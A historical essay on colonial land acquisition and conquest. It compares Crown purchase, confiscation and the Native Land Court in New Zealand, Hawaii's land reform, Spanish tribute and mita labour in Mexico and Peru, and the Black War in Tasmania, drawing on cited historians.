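Britain decided to annex New Zealand partly because settlers and speculators were already claiming to have bought much of it. The British representative, William Hobson, had almost no soldiers. In February 1840 he offered the chiefs a treaty at Waitangi, in the far north. About 540 chiefs signed over the following months, nearly all of them signing the Māori version.

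In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" to Queen Victoria and kept possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The missionary Henry Williams, who translated the treaty overnight, rendered sovereignty as *kāwanatanga*, a word made from "governor". The Māori text also promised the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga* (full chieftainship) over their lands, villages and treasures. A chief could reasonably have understood that a governor would control the settlers while he kept ruling his own people.

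The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates breaches of the treaty, concluded in 2014 that the chiefs who signed in the north in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. In a 2022 book, the legal historian Ned Fletcher argued that the English and Māori texts are closer in meaning than most people think, because the British drafters of the English text expected Māori to keep governing themselves. Settler governments later acted as if the chiefs had given up everything the English text said they had, and Fletcher's reading also makes that harder to defend.

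### One buyer again

The English text also gave the Crown pre-emption, the exclusive right to buy Māori land, which the government made law in 1841. Boast, in *Te tango whenua*, thinks the government did this mainly because pre-emption was standard British practice, and partly to protect Māori from private buyers. Māori did need some protection, as the New Zealand Company, a private colonisation business, claimed to have bought 20 million acres in 1839 for goods worth about £45,000. A government commission reviewed claims of this kind covering 9.3 million acres and upheld claims to less than half a million acres.

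*Conquest by Contract* (Banner 2000) describes how cheaply the government bought land once it was the only buyer. Between 1846 and 1853 it bought 32.6 million acres, nearly half the country, for less than a halfpenny an acre, when a pound was worth 240 pence. Most of this land was in the South Island, where fewer than 3,000 Māori lived. Walter Mantell, who did much of the buying there, estimated in 1856 that he had bought land worth over £2 million for £5,000 and a promise of schools and hospitals that the government had not kept.

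Many Māori wanted to sell to settlers instead. In 1844 Governor Robert FitzRoy allowed this subject to a tax, which he soon cut to a penny an acre, and private sales surged. The British government recalled him, and in 1846 the colony made private purchases a crime.

In Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, the government paid about 6 pence an acre from 1851 to 1862. Private buyers, who entered the market in 1865, paid 27 times as much. This gap exaggerates the effect of pre-emption, the government's sole right to buy, because private buyers bought about a tenth as much land, perhaps the best of it, in a district that now had more farms. The years 1871–84 give a better comparison because the government and private buyers were both active. The government paid 53 per cent of the private price, mainly because it could bar rivals from any block it announced it wanted. By this measure,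 being the only buyer cut the price by about half, although Banner notes that private prices were also low because the government was selling so much cheap land.

### The refusal to sell

By the mid-1850s many North Island tribes had agreed to stop selling land. In 1858 several of them made Te Wherowhero the first Māori king. Tribes that joined the Kīngitanga, or King movement, put their land under his authority, and he could forbid its sale.

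Agreements not to sell usually fail because each member can profit by breaking them. Banner argues that the Māori agreement not to sell land held partly because of pre-emption, which made the government the only buyer. Restricting supply normally raises the price and tempts someone to sell, but the government would not pay more. A sale also required broad agreement within the tribe, so a minority could block it.

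By about 1860, settlers outnumbered Māori, as Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land* shows, and they wanted farms in the North Island. In March 1860 the government began a war in Taranaki to enforce a land purchase that the senior local chief, Wiremu Kīngi, had forbidden. In July 1863 Governor George Grey invaded the Waikato, the centre of the Kīngitanga.

### What conquest cost

Lorincz's 2008 review of Banner's later book, *Possessing the Pacific*, puts the British force in the 1860s at more than 10,000 men. Including colonial troops, the government had about 14,000 at the height of the Waikato campaign. Some 4,000 Māori fought them there, but seldom more than 2,000 at once, because their families needed them to farm.

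The historian James Belich argued in *The New Zealand Wars and the Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict* (1986) that Māori made up for much of this difference with field engineering. During the Musket Wars they had redesigned the *pā*, or fortified village, to withstand gunfire. Keane describes a light outer fence that slowed attackers while the defenders fired at them from a trench behind a second fence. Māori later added covered bunkers to protect against British artillery. In April 1864, at Gate Pā near Tauranga, about 1,700 British troops shelled some 230 Māori for most of a day and then charged. The defenders, who had survived in their bunkers, killed or wounded more than 100 men before slipping away that night. Māori could build another pā in a few weeks, so the army gained very little by taking an empty one.

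Some military historians think Belich overstates how new these trenches were and how often Māori won. The British did conquer most of the Waikato within a year. At Pāterangi, the strongest line of forts, they marched around the defences by night and attacked the farming village that fed the garrison. Two months after Gate Pā, they caught Māori in unfinished trenches nearby and killed more than 100. The forts increased British losses in each attack but could not solve the problem of keeping farmers at war with a professional army.

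British taxpayers paid for most of that army, while the colonists expected to get the land. The colony's premier, Alfred Domett, had proposed confiscating rebels' land in May 1863, two months before the invasion. The New Zealand Settlements Act allowed this in December 1863. Newsroom's *Stolen Māori land no abstract concept* (2019) explains that the government meant to cover its war costs by selling the confiscated land. The British commander, Duncan Cameron, came to believe that the colonists were prolonging the war to get land. Britain began withdrawing its regiments in 1865, and the last left in 1870.

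The colony fought smaller campaigns with its own troops and Māori allies until 1872. It left the Kīngitanga alone in the hills south of the Waikato, still known as the King Country, until the 1880s. This suggests that settlers had been keener on conquest when Britain was paying for it, although by then they also had another way to get land.

The government confiscated more than three million acres, including some from tribes that had fought on its side. It later returned or paid for about half, but the land or money often went to the wrong people. In 1869 Donald McLean, the minister for Māori affairs, called the confiscations an expensive mistake.

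### How the Native Land Court worked

Laws of 1862 and 1865 suspended pre-emption and set up a Native Land Court to decide who owned each block of Māori land. Owners could then sell to anyone. Supporters argued that individual titles would encourage farming and allow more Māori men to vote, since voters had to hold property. The laws also removed the two conditions that had held the Kīngitanga's agreement together. Private buyers could now offer more than the government, and one person could start a sale that most of the tribe opposed.

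Any member of a tribe could start a case by applying for title. The others then had to take part or risk losing their rights, because judges usually considered only evidence heard in court and would not reopen a case for people who had missed it.

The claimants then had to pay for a survey, which Boast says could easily cost 20 to 25 per cent of the land's value. They also paid court fees of £1 a day and often a lawyer. Hearings took place in settler towns and could last for months, so whole communities camped nearby and bought food on credit. Wī Pere, a chief from the Gisborne area, told an inquiry that at one sitting the food bill had equalled the value of the land. Boast considers this an extreme case.

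Banner explains that Māori could not recover their costs by charging more, as sellers often can, because settlers could instead buy from the millions of acres the government was selling, and most Māori had nothing to sell but land.

Next, the court named the owners. The 1865 Act allowed no more than ten names on a certificate. It also let the court register land in a tribe's name or divide it into smaller blocks, but judges usually picked ten people. The ten may have been meant as trustees, but in law they owned all the land. In Hawke's Bay, land belonging to nearly 4,000 people passed to 250. Merchants gave the new owners generous credit, and an official inquiry in 1873 found that nearly all the sales it examined had been made to pay debts.

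In 1873 Parliament replaced the ten-owner rule with a list of every owner. This was fairer, but buyers could now go after each owner's share separately. English law let a settler who leased one share graze his cattle over the whole block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people each have a share worth £4 to them if nobody sells, but only £1 once a settler's cattle graze the land. He offers £2 a share. If all 500 refuse, each keeps £4. But anyone who expects even one other owner to accept should sell too, and get £2 rather than £1. The settler can get land worth £2,000 to its owners for £1,000.

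The government resumed buying Māori land in the 1870s. In some districts it let Māori buy goods at local stores on its account, then took land for the debt, much as Jefferson had proposed in 1803. It could also bar rival buyers, so debtors could not sell their land to someone else and repay the government in cash. Government agents bought whatever shares in a block they could, had the court divide the block, then returned to buy the remaining shares.

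Judges did not always do what the government wanted. At Tauranga the court insisted on hearing cases ministers had told it not to hear, and Parliament had to pass a law to stop it. But the judges shared the government's main aim. Francis Fenton, the first chief judge, wrote in 1871 that no one could transfer a whole country's land between races "without suffering to the weaker race".

### How much land each method took

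| Method | Period | Acres |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchase, mostly under pre-emption | 1840–65 | About 44 million |
| Confiscation | From 1863 | More than 3 million, about half later returned or paid for |
| Sale through the Native Land Court | 1865–99 | About 11 million |

The first figure is two-thirds of the country's 66 million acres, the share that Boast and Tupu.nz both give. The last figure comes from Banner and covers only the North Island.

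Māori lost by far the most land through purchase, but acreage is a poor guide to the harm. According to NZHistory's *Maori land loss, 1860-2000*, the early purchases included nearly 99 per cent of the South Island, where few Māori lived. The court's 11 million acres were in the North Island, where nearly all Māori lived. The confiscations covered even less land but included the Waikato, where Māori farmers had been supplying Auckland with wheat.

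Māori owned nearly all the land in 1840, about a third in 1865, 11 per cent in 1911 and 8 per cent by 1920. Today about 5 per cent of the country is Māori land. Banner concludes that Māori would hardly have been worse off by 1900 if they had been conquered outright.

### Hawaii's own land reform

Hawaii was still an independent kingdom when it introduced private land titles. Until then the king could take back land from anyone, including chiefs and foreigners. In the Māhele, or division, of 1848, King Kamehameha III and about 250 chiefs divided their claims to the land. The king then gave a large part of his share to the government. An 1850 law let foreigners buy land, and another let commoners claim the plots they farmed.

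Foreign residents had pressed for the change, but the king and chiefs had their own reasons. They feared a foreign power would annex the islands, and their American advisers told them such a power would be more likely to respect land titles like its own. This partly worked. When the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898, it recognised private titles but took over the former lands of the Crown and government.

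Commoners received less than 1 per cent of the land, because many did not know how to claim it or missed the deadline. Many chiefs were in debt and sold their land to foreigners, whose sugar plantations soon covered much of the best land. Fear of a foreign army influenced the kingdom's decision to create these titles, though no army had forced it to. According to Lorincz, Banner judges the reform more kindly than some Hawaiian historians do.

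### Why colonists bought land in some places and took it in others

In *Possessing the Pacific*, Banner asks why Britain bought land in New Zealand but took it without payment in Australia. The Publishers Weekly review of the book lists his three main factors as farming, political organisation and the speed of settlement. Farming mattered most, because the British associated owning land with cultivating it, and Māori had fenced gardens that any visitor could recognise.

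Who came first also mattered. Australia's first colonists arrived with a well-armed government expedition, while New Zealand's came as individuals who could not have taken land by force. Settlers who had bought land wanted the government to accept that Māori had owned it, since their titles depended on this. Settlers who had paid nothing wanted the opposite, so an early decision either way was hard to reverse.

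Political organisation helps explain the difference between Tonga and Fiji. Tonga had a central government that let foreigners lease land but not buy it. Fiji had several rival rulers, some of whom sold land, and by 1870 settlers held much of its farmland. A single official could also make a large difference. After Britain annexed Fiji, Governor Arthur Gordon rejected almost two-thirds of the settlers' claims and banned further sales.

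Lorincz thinks Banner underestimates the importance of military strength. American settlers in California had two centuries of experience with Native landowners further east, so ignorance cannot explain why they refused to buy land. Peoples who farmed also tended to be more numerous and better able to fight, which makes the effects of farming and military strength hard to separate. British Columbia gives Banner some support. Its coastal peoples were well armed but lived mainly by fishing, and the colony stopped buying their land after 14 small treaties. But smallpox killed a large part of them in 1862, so they were also becoming easier to defeat.

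### The Waitangi settlements

Early recognition of Māori ownership did little to keep land in Māori hands, but it gave later generations a legal basis for their claims. Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 and in 1985 let it examine events as far back as 1840. The tribunal investigates claims but can usually only make recommendations, so tribes negotiate with the government afterward. In 1987 the Court of Appeal stopped the government from transferring public land to state companies without protecting Māori claims to it, which gave ministers a practical reason to settle.

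The Waikato tribes settled their claim over confiscated land in 1995 for NZ$170 million, partly in land, and an apology that Queen Elizabeth II signed into law in person. Their negotiators had valued the land at about $12 billion, so the settlement was worth roughly 1.4 per cent of their estimate. By 2018 the government had agreed to pay all tribes a total of about $2.2 billion. These sums are far below any plausible value of the land, although estimates in the billions include everything later owners built around it.

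In 1998 Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe of the South Island, also received $170 million for losses that included the land Mantell had helped to buy. The settlement gave the tribe the first right to buy much of the surplus government land in its territory at the market price. Ngāi Tahu has since built up assets of well over $1 billion.

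## Mexico and Peru, conquest for labour and tribute

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru wanted the inhabitants' labour and tribute, because millions of farmers there already gave goods and work to a ruler. Three centuries later, settlers in New Zealand wanted Māori land and had little use for Māori labour.

### The siege of Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The strongest power in the region was the Aztec Empire, an alliance of three cities led by Tenochtitlan, now Mexico City. Many of its subject towns resented paying tribute, and it had fought the independent state of Tlaxcala for generations. The Tlaxcalans also fought Cortés at first, but then decided he would be more useful as an ally.

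Cortés entered Tenochtitlan that November and took its ruler, Moctezuma, captive. The city rose against him the next summer. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards tried to escape along a causeway, and several hundred of them died, or more than 1,000 by some estimates. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could have killed them but chose to renew the alliance.

Smallpox reached Mexico that year with another Spanish expedition. It spread to Tenochtitlan within months and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. In May 1521 Cortés besieged the city with 900 to 1,300 Spanish infantry, 86 horsemen, 16 cannon and 13 small warships built for the surrounding lake. Estimates of his Indigenous allies range from 50,000 to 200,000, and even at the lowest estimate they were about 97 per cent of his army. Tenochtitlan ran short of food and fresh water and fell on 13 August.

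### The capture of Atahualpa

Francisco Pizarro reached Cajamarca, in the highlands of Peru, in November 1532 with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a three-year civil war and had a large army camped nearby. He came to meet Pizarro in the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings, killed at least 2,000 people and captured Atahualpa without losing any of their own men.

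Atahualpa had his subjects bring a huge ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro took it and executed him in July 1533. Many of Huáscar's supporters then welcomed the Spaniards, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Huancas and Cañari, fought on their side. The Spaniards took Cusco, the capital, that November and installed Manco, another of Atahualpa's half-brothers, as ruler. In 1536 Manco rebelled and besieged Cusco for ten months. A smaller Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

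### Allies, horses and smallpox

*Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan more to smallpox than to Spanish strategy. But the disease also killed Cortés's allies, including one of Tlaxcala's leading lords, and the weakened city still held out for eleven weeks. Most of the Spaniards were immune, and they gained politically when allied towns asked Cortés to choose successors for their dead lords. In Peru, an epidemic in the 1520s probably helped cause the civil war by killing the emperor and his heir. Many historians think it was smallpox, but the surviving descriptions are too vague to confirm this.

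Horses and steel gave the Spaniards a large advantage on open ground and a much smaller one elsewhere. During Manco's rebellion, Inca forces destroyed several Spanish columns in narrow mountain passes. When the same forces attacked Lima, on the flat coast, Spanish cavalry and local allies defeated them. Better weapons help explain how a few hundred Spaniards could survive among enemies and win particular battles, but surrounding Tenochtitlan, a city of perhaps 200,000 people, required tens of thousands of fighters, porters and canoe crews.

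Alliances therefore seem the most important cause in Mexico. In Peru the civil war and the capture of Atahualpa probably mattered more at first, because they left a highly centralised state without an accepted ruler. Garfias and Sellars point out in *From Conquest to Centralization* that when the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés, it was far from clear that victory would bring Spanish rule over all of Mexico. The Tlaxcalans were trying to remove a local enemy, as were the bankers who later helped overthrow the nawab of Bengal.

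### How many people died

Nobody counted the people of Mexico before the conquest. According to Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha (2022), in *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears*, the first influential estimate, from 1948, put the population of central Mexico at 11 million in 1519 and 2 million in 1607, a loss of 82 per cent. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah later raised the starting figure to about 25 million and estimated that no more than 1.4 million people remained in 1605, a loss of about 95 per cent. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* still uses the figure of 25 million. At the low extreme, Ángel Rosenblat estimated that all of Mexico had only 4.5 million people.

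Population estimates differ so much partly because scholars have to work backwards from records of tribute. A province listed as owing 8,000 cloaks a year would have had 40,000 people if each family wove one cloak and had five members, but only 16,000 if each family wove two and had four members. Scholars must also guess how many people paid no tribute, and how fast the population fell before the first Spanish counts.

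Estimates of deaths depend on the same guesses. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) gives 5 to 8 million deaths from smallpox in 1519–20 and another 7 to 17 million from the epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. Even the lower figures add up to 12 million, more than the 1948 estimate of the whole population. Births between the epidemics could make up the difference, but these death tolls aren't independent evidence for a high starting population.

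The cause of the two later epidemics, known at the time as *cocoliztli*, the Nahuatl word for pestilence, is also uncertain. Acuna-Soto and colleagues use tree rings and old medical accounts to argue that they were native fevers carried by rodents and made worse by drought. Other researchers have found salmonella in the teeth of people buried during the first of the two. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* (2021) treats the cause as unknown. If the disease was native, contact with Europeans cannot explain these deaths by itself, and hunger, overwork and forced resettlement may have made people more likely to die.

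Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues followed 1,093 settlements in central Mexico recorded in a Spanish survey of 1548. Their average population fell from 2,377 to 128 by 1646, and 36 per cent of them had disappeared by 1790. Some of the missing people had moved, because Spanish officials merged shrinking villages into new towns. For Peru, the historian Noble David Cook estimated 9 million people in 1520 and about 600,000 Indigenous people a century later, but his starting figure is as uncertain as those for Mexico.

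### Taking over the tribute

The Spanish Crown had paid for little of the conquest and had few officials in America. It needed to reward the conquerors, get labour for itself, and stop its own colonists from becoming too powerful. Abad and Maurer call these aims a trilemma in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America*. The Crown first responded by granting *encomiendas*, each of which gave its holder the tribute and labour of particular communities. The holder, or *encomendero*, was supposed to defend the area and convert its people to Christianity, but he did not own their land.

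Garfias and Sellars describe this as indirect rule. Towns in central Mexico were already organised to pay the Aztecs, so their lords could keep collecting tribute and hand it to a Spaniard. Removing the population would have destroyed most of what the conquerors had won. In a hypothetical valley, 1,000 families each pay tribute worth 5 a year. If the conquerors drove them out and brought in 50 Spanish farmers who could each pay 20, annual revenue would fall from 5,000 to 1,000.

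Encomenderos still had reasons to demand too much, because their grants usually lasted only one or two lifetimes and the Crown might end them sooner. The Crown had a longer-term interest in the taxpayers, and it had already seen forced mining help destroy the population of the Caribbean islands. In 1542 it tried to phase out the encomienda, but encomenderos in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, the Crown's chief representative there.

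The Crown gradually replaced encomenderos with its own salaried officials. Garfias and Sellars found that it did so faster in the parts of Mexico where the population fell most. The decline made revolt less likely and left encomenderos with less tribute to fight for. In Yucatán, where the population stayed denser, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century. Spaniards also took over farmland in central Mexico as its owners died, so the value of tribute did not protect Indigenous land once most of the people who paid it were dead.

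The Spanish did much worse where nobody had collected tribute before them. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no capital to capture and no tax system to take over. After 1598 they drove the Spanish out of seven towns, and in 1641 Spain accepted the Biobío River as a frontier. The Mapuche had also learned to fight on horseback by then, so their lack of a central government cannot fully explain their success.

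### The draft for Potosí

Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, had the largest silver deposits in the Spanish Empire. Free workers mined them in the 1550s, but epidemics then made labour scarce and wages rose. In 1573 Viceroy Francisco de Toledo responded with a rotating labour draft called the *mita*. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) describes how it worked. More than 200 communities had to send one-seventh of their adult men at a time, 14,181 to Potosí and 3,280 to Huancavelica, whose mines produced the mercury used to refine silver. Some men walked 1,000 kilometres each way. Local leaders had to deliver the workers or pay in silver to hire replacements.

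The name came from the Incas, who had required married men to work for the state for several months a year, mostly on farms. One-seventh was much less than the half of Aleut men whom Russians later drafted in Alaska. But the mines paid conscripts well below what they needed to live on and relied on their home communities to help feed them. Dell writes that this is why the Crown tried to protect communal farmland in the drafted districts and to keep out large Spanish estates, which would have competed for the same workers.

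Many people escaped the mita labour draft. *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (Abad and Maurer, 2025) reports that some communities paid silver instead of sending workers, others recorded suspiciously many newborn girls, and the people of Jauja refused to go. Men who moved to another community no longer owed service, but they gave up their right to farmland at home. The number of workers who reached Potosí fell far below the official quota long before Spain abolished the mita in 1812.

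### The mita boundary today

Dell used the boundary of the drafted area to test whether the mita still affects living standards. She chose a stretch in southern Peru where districts on both sides had similar altitudes and ethnic makeup. Spanish officials had also set similar tribute rates on both sides in 1572, just before the draft began, which suggests that neither side was richer then. If nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary, a sudden difference in income there today should be an effect of the mita.

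In a 2001 survey, households in the former mita districts consumed about 25 per cent less than those outside. Stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among schoolchildren in these districts, in a region where 40 per cent of children were stunted. The consumption result is less certain. When Dell used her most flexible adjustment for gradual geographic differences, her estimate for districts within 100 kilometres of the mita boundary stayed about the same, but its margin of error ranged from roughly half less consumption to about a tenth more.

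Dell hypothesizes that keeping large estates out of the mita districts later harmed those districts. Estate owners elsewhere had secure titles and the political connections to get roads built. In the mita districts, independent Peru abolished communal landholding without giving farmers enforceable titles, and outsiders then took much of the land through lawsuits and violence.

Abad and Maurer dispute Dell's result. They traced 500 Indigenous settlements across Peru and found drafted and exempt communities mixed together, with no clear boundary between them. In their data, communities subject to forced labour lost more people in the first century but recovered before independence, and show no difference today in literacy, roads or light visible at night. They argue that Dell put many places on the wrong side of the line. Random errors of that kind would normally hide a difference rather than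 create one, so they don't explain her result. But her boundary could follow some other difference between the districts. The two studies also measured different things, since Abad and Maurer included the encomienda and did not examine household consumption.

Spain ruled both sides of Dell's boundary, so even if she is right, her study measures only the lasting effect of one labour draft. It cannot show how much poorer conquest made Peru as a whole, or what would have happened if the Spaniards had traded with the Incas.

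### Tlaxcala's privileges

Tlaxcala did better than most of Cortés's allies. Nobody wrote down what he had promised its leaders, and Spanish officials ignored much of it, so Tlaxcala's council sought new promises in writing. In 1535 Charles V gave Tlaxcala the title of city and agreed to keep it directly under the Crown, which protected it from encomenderos. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* describes how the council kept lobbying for privileges and, around 1552, commissioned a large painted cloth that showed Tlaxcala's warriors helping conquer Mexico.

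Tlaxcalans kept their own government and much of their land, and their nobles could ride horses and carry weapons. In 1591 about 400 families moved north to help settle a dangerous frontier in exchange for land and freedom from tribute. But those who stayed still owed the Crown maize, and the council spent almost two centuries petitioning against tribute. Spaniards acquired estates in the province, and epidemics killed most of its people. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* shows a collection of Tlaxcala's royal privileges dated 1732–1808, when its leaders were still reminding the Crown of their loyalty. The privileges ended when Mexico became independent in 1821, but Tlaxcala stayed separate from its neighbours and is now Mexico's smallest state.

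Tlaxcala's written grants lasted much longer than the American promise to the Lakota about the Black Hills, although neither people could enforce the terms alone. The Crown often had reasons to side with Indigenous communities against colonists, who competed with it for labour and tribute, whereas American settlers could vote for the government that broke the treaty. A community did not have to be an ally to get the Crown's help. Huaquechula, a nearby town in a fertile valley, also had some success appealing to the Crown against settlers who took its land and demanded too much labour.

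### Cochineal and the limits of coercion

A few communities had something closer to trade. Cochineal, an insect that Mexican farmers raised on cactus, was the world's best source of red dye until the late nineteenth century. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues compared 74 settlements that produced it before the conquest with others of similar size, climate and exposure to disease. The cochineal settlements were 13 percentage points more likely to still exist in 1790, and their populations were 1.7 times as large.

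Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues attribute this to three conditions. Europeans wanted the dye, they could not produce it elsewhere, and they found it hard to supervise the delicate work of raising the insects. Gold met only the first condition fully, because Spaniards could seize a mine and watch the miners. Cacao did not meet the second, because foreign planters soon grew it in other colonies. Settlements that had produced gold or cacao lasted longer than similar places but were no larger by 1790. Those that had supplied quetzal feathers, which Aztec nobles prized and Europeans did not, did worse than similar places.

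Even this trade may have involved force. Spanish officials paid farmers for much of the cochineal in advance, and historians have long described these loans as compulsory. But Jeremy Baskes, who studied the trade's records, argues that farmers generally chose to take them because they had no other source of credit.

Most communities had only their labour and crops to offer, and the Spaniards could take both. Because the Spaniards needed workers, the Crown had a reason to limit the mita and let villages keep farmland and their own leaders. Villagers sometimes ran away, bought their way out or won a lawsuit, but they were not free to stop supplying the Spaniards, whereas Cree hunters could stop visiting York Factory. Many communities survived as subjects of Spain, usually with far fewer people than before the conquest.

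## Tasmania and Australia, settlement without treaties

Spain needed Indigenous workers in Mexico and Peru, but Britain sent convicts to work in its Australian colonies. It founded New South Wales in 1788 and settled Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, in 1803. It made no treaty and bought no land in either place. Settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians bartered a little in the early years. By 1835, almost none of the island's first people still lived on their own land.

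### Kangaroo hunters and sealers

Nobody counted the Aboriginal Tasmanians in 1803, and estimates of their number run from 3,000 to 10,000. Clements (2013), in *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen’s Land*, estimates about 3,500, while the historian Lyndall Ryan prefers about 7,000. The Aboriginal Tasmanians lived by hunting and gathering in bands of 30 to 80 people.

The first 49 colonists soon ran short of food, and for most of the next decade they relied on kangaroo meat. Convicts with dogs could catch kangaroos themselves, so the colonists didn't need to buy meat from Aboriginal hunters and instead competed with them for the same animals. In May 1804 soldiers fired on a large group of Aboriginal people who were probably hunting near the first settlement. Accounts of the number killed range from three to about 50.

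Colonists also kidnapped Aboriginal children and used many of them as servants. In 1822 there were 16 male convicts for every female convict. Some men on the frontier paid Aboriginal women for sex, and others abducted them. Governors issued orders against these crimes, but Clements found that no governor punished anyone for mistreating Aboriginal people in the first two decades of settlement.

Seal hunters in Bass Strait, north of Tasmania, did more trading. Until at least 1816, some of them gave coastal bands seal carcasses and European goods in exchange for women, or for help in raiding other bands for women. As in the African slave trade, two groups could strike a bargain that left a third enslaved. Increasingly, the sealers raided camps themselves, shooting the men and carrying off women and girls. A study of the surviving records identified 50 sealers who together had held at least 124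 women.

When seals became scarce, the sealers lived largely on what these women hunted and gathered. Like the Aleut sea otter hunters, the women had skills their captors needed, but this did not free them. The sea kept them from escaping and their relatives from rescuing them.

### Wool and the Black War

In the 1820s the government gave land to settlers who arrived with money, and assigned them convicts to work it. The settlers wanted open grassland for sheep. Aboriginal people hunted on this grassland and had kept it open by burning. The number of colonists rose from fewer than 2,000 in 1815 to more than 12,000 in 1824. Clements estimates that only about 1,000 Aboriginal people were left in the eastern half of the island by then.

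The Black War lasted from about 1824 to 1831. Aboriginal bands attacked isolated huts by day to resist the invasion, avenge killings and abductions, and get food and blankets. Colonists attacked Aboriginal camps at night, when they could find the camps by their fires. About 220 colonists died and a similar number were wounded. Most estimates of Aboriginal deaths are between 600 and 900.

The owners of the largest estates often lived in Hobart or Launceston, the two main towns, and left the work to convicts and former convicts, who made up most of the colonists killed. The British government kept nearly 1,000 soldiers on the island in 1829. The settlers who gained most from the land therefore bore little of the danger or expense of fighting its Aboriginal owners, whom they had paid nothing.

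Governor George Arthur declared martial law against Aboriginal people in the settled districts in 1828. In October 1830 he sent about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a long line, hoping to drive the remaining bands onto a peninsula in the south-east. The "Black Line" advanced for about seven weeks, captured two people and killed two more. The bands slipped through it easily, but the size of the force may have shown them how badly outnumbered they were.

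### Robinson's promises and Flinders Island

Arthur had more success with George Augustus Robinson, a Hobart builder who travelled through the bush from 1830 with a party of Aboriginal envoys, including a young woman named Truganini. They persuaded several bands to stop fighting. On the last day of 1831 Robinson's party met Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta, two of the main war leaders, who had only 24 people left with them. The two leaders agreed to go with Robinson to Hobart to meet the governor. Robinson's later expeditions to the west coast relied more on force, and his party captured some people at gunpoint.

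Robinson wrote in his journal in August 1831 that he had made an offer to Mannalargenna, a leader from the north-east. If the attacks stopped, Mannalargenna's people could stay in their own district, with food, clothing and a white man to protect them. Instead, the government sent nearly everyone who surrendered to Flinders Island in Bass Strait. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that those who surrendered expected to return home.

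In 1846 eight Aboriginal men on the island petitioned Queen Victoria. They said they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country under an agreement Robinson made for them with Arthur, and that they had kept their side of it. The petitioners wanted better treatment, so they had a reason to describe the surrender as a bargain. But Robinson's journal shows that he had made promises, and he had no obvious motive to invent a promise that the government then broke.

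About 200 people went to Flinders Island. Most of them died there, mainly of influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and only 47 remained when the government moved the settlement back to the Tasmanian mainland in 1847. The Aboriginal Tasmanians had no way to make Arthur keep Robinson's promises once they had stopped fighting and left their country.

Tasmanian Aboriginal people survive today, although many newspapers and books called Truganini the last of them when she died in 1876. Others outlived her, and families descended from Aboriginal women of the Bass Strait islands had kept a community there. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, but some of them have ancestors from elsewhere in Australia.

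### The dispute over numbers and genocide

In *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History* (2002), Keith Windschuttle argued that historians had greatly exaggerated the killing of Aboriginal people. He put the original population at about 2,000 and accepted only about 120 recorded killings as plausible. He blamed disease for most of the decline, and he described Aboriginal attacks as robbery and murder, not war. He also found mistakes in Ryan's footnotes, and she acknowledged some of them.

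Windschuttle's critics replied that records of killings must be incomplete. A convict who shot people at a remote camp had good reason to keep quiet, and few survivors could tell an official what had happened. After the killings at Cape Grim in 1828, the manager of the company whose shepherds did the shooting reported six dead, but one of the shepherds later told Robinson that they had killed about 30. Clements agrees with Windschuttle that historians should handle the evidence dispassionately, but thinks Windschuttle fell well short of this.

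| Source | Aboriginal people killed in the war |
|---|---|
| Windschuttle (1803–34) | About 120 |
| Ryan, reviewing Clements's later book | More than 600, out of about 1,000 in the war zone |
| Clements's publisher, UQP (1825–31) | About 1,000 |

The middle figure, from Ryan's *Noted works* (2014), fits the other evidence best. The 1,000 deaths in UQP's *The Black War* would equal the whole eastern population that Clements estimated for 1824, yet some of those people survived to surrender. If Windschuttle's total is right, disease must have killed several hundred people in about seven years, but there is little record of an epidemic that severe among the eastern bands. Events before 1824 are much less certain. If 7,000 people lived on the island in 1803, thousands of deaths before the war must have gone unrecorded.

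Whether the Tasmanians suffered genocide can be judged without settling these numbers, because the United Nations convention of 1948 requires an intention to destroy a people in whole or in part. In 1981 Ryan called the Tasmanians victims of a conscious policy of genocide. Reynolds doubted in 2001 that the colonial government had intended to destroy them. Some settlers openly called for extermination, but in 1830 the colonial secretary in London warned Arthur that a policy aimed at extinction would permanently stain Britain's reputation.

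Another historian, Tom Lawson, argued in 2014 that it was still a British genocide, because the government kept supporting a colony it knew was destroying the island's people. There is only weak evidence of an official plan to kill them all, but much stronger evidence that the government wanted them off the land and accepted that many would die as a result.

### Why Britain did not buy Australia

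In 1768 the British government told James Cook to claim land in any inhabited southern continent only "with the consent of the natives". When it was looking for somewhere to send convicts in the 1780s, it first tried to buy an island in the Gambia River. Banner (2005), in *Why Terra Nullius?*, asks why Britain nevertheless treated Australia as terra nullius, or land belonging to nobody.

His answer begins with the reports of Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks, who visited in 1770 and described a nearly empty continent whose few inhabitants did not farm. Many educated Europeans believed that people came to own land by cultivating it, and that hunters had no property in land and little government. Banks told a parliamentary committee that 500 men could settle there without serious opposition. He also thought a purchase was impossible because "there was nothing we could offer that they would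 take".

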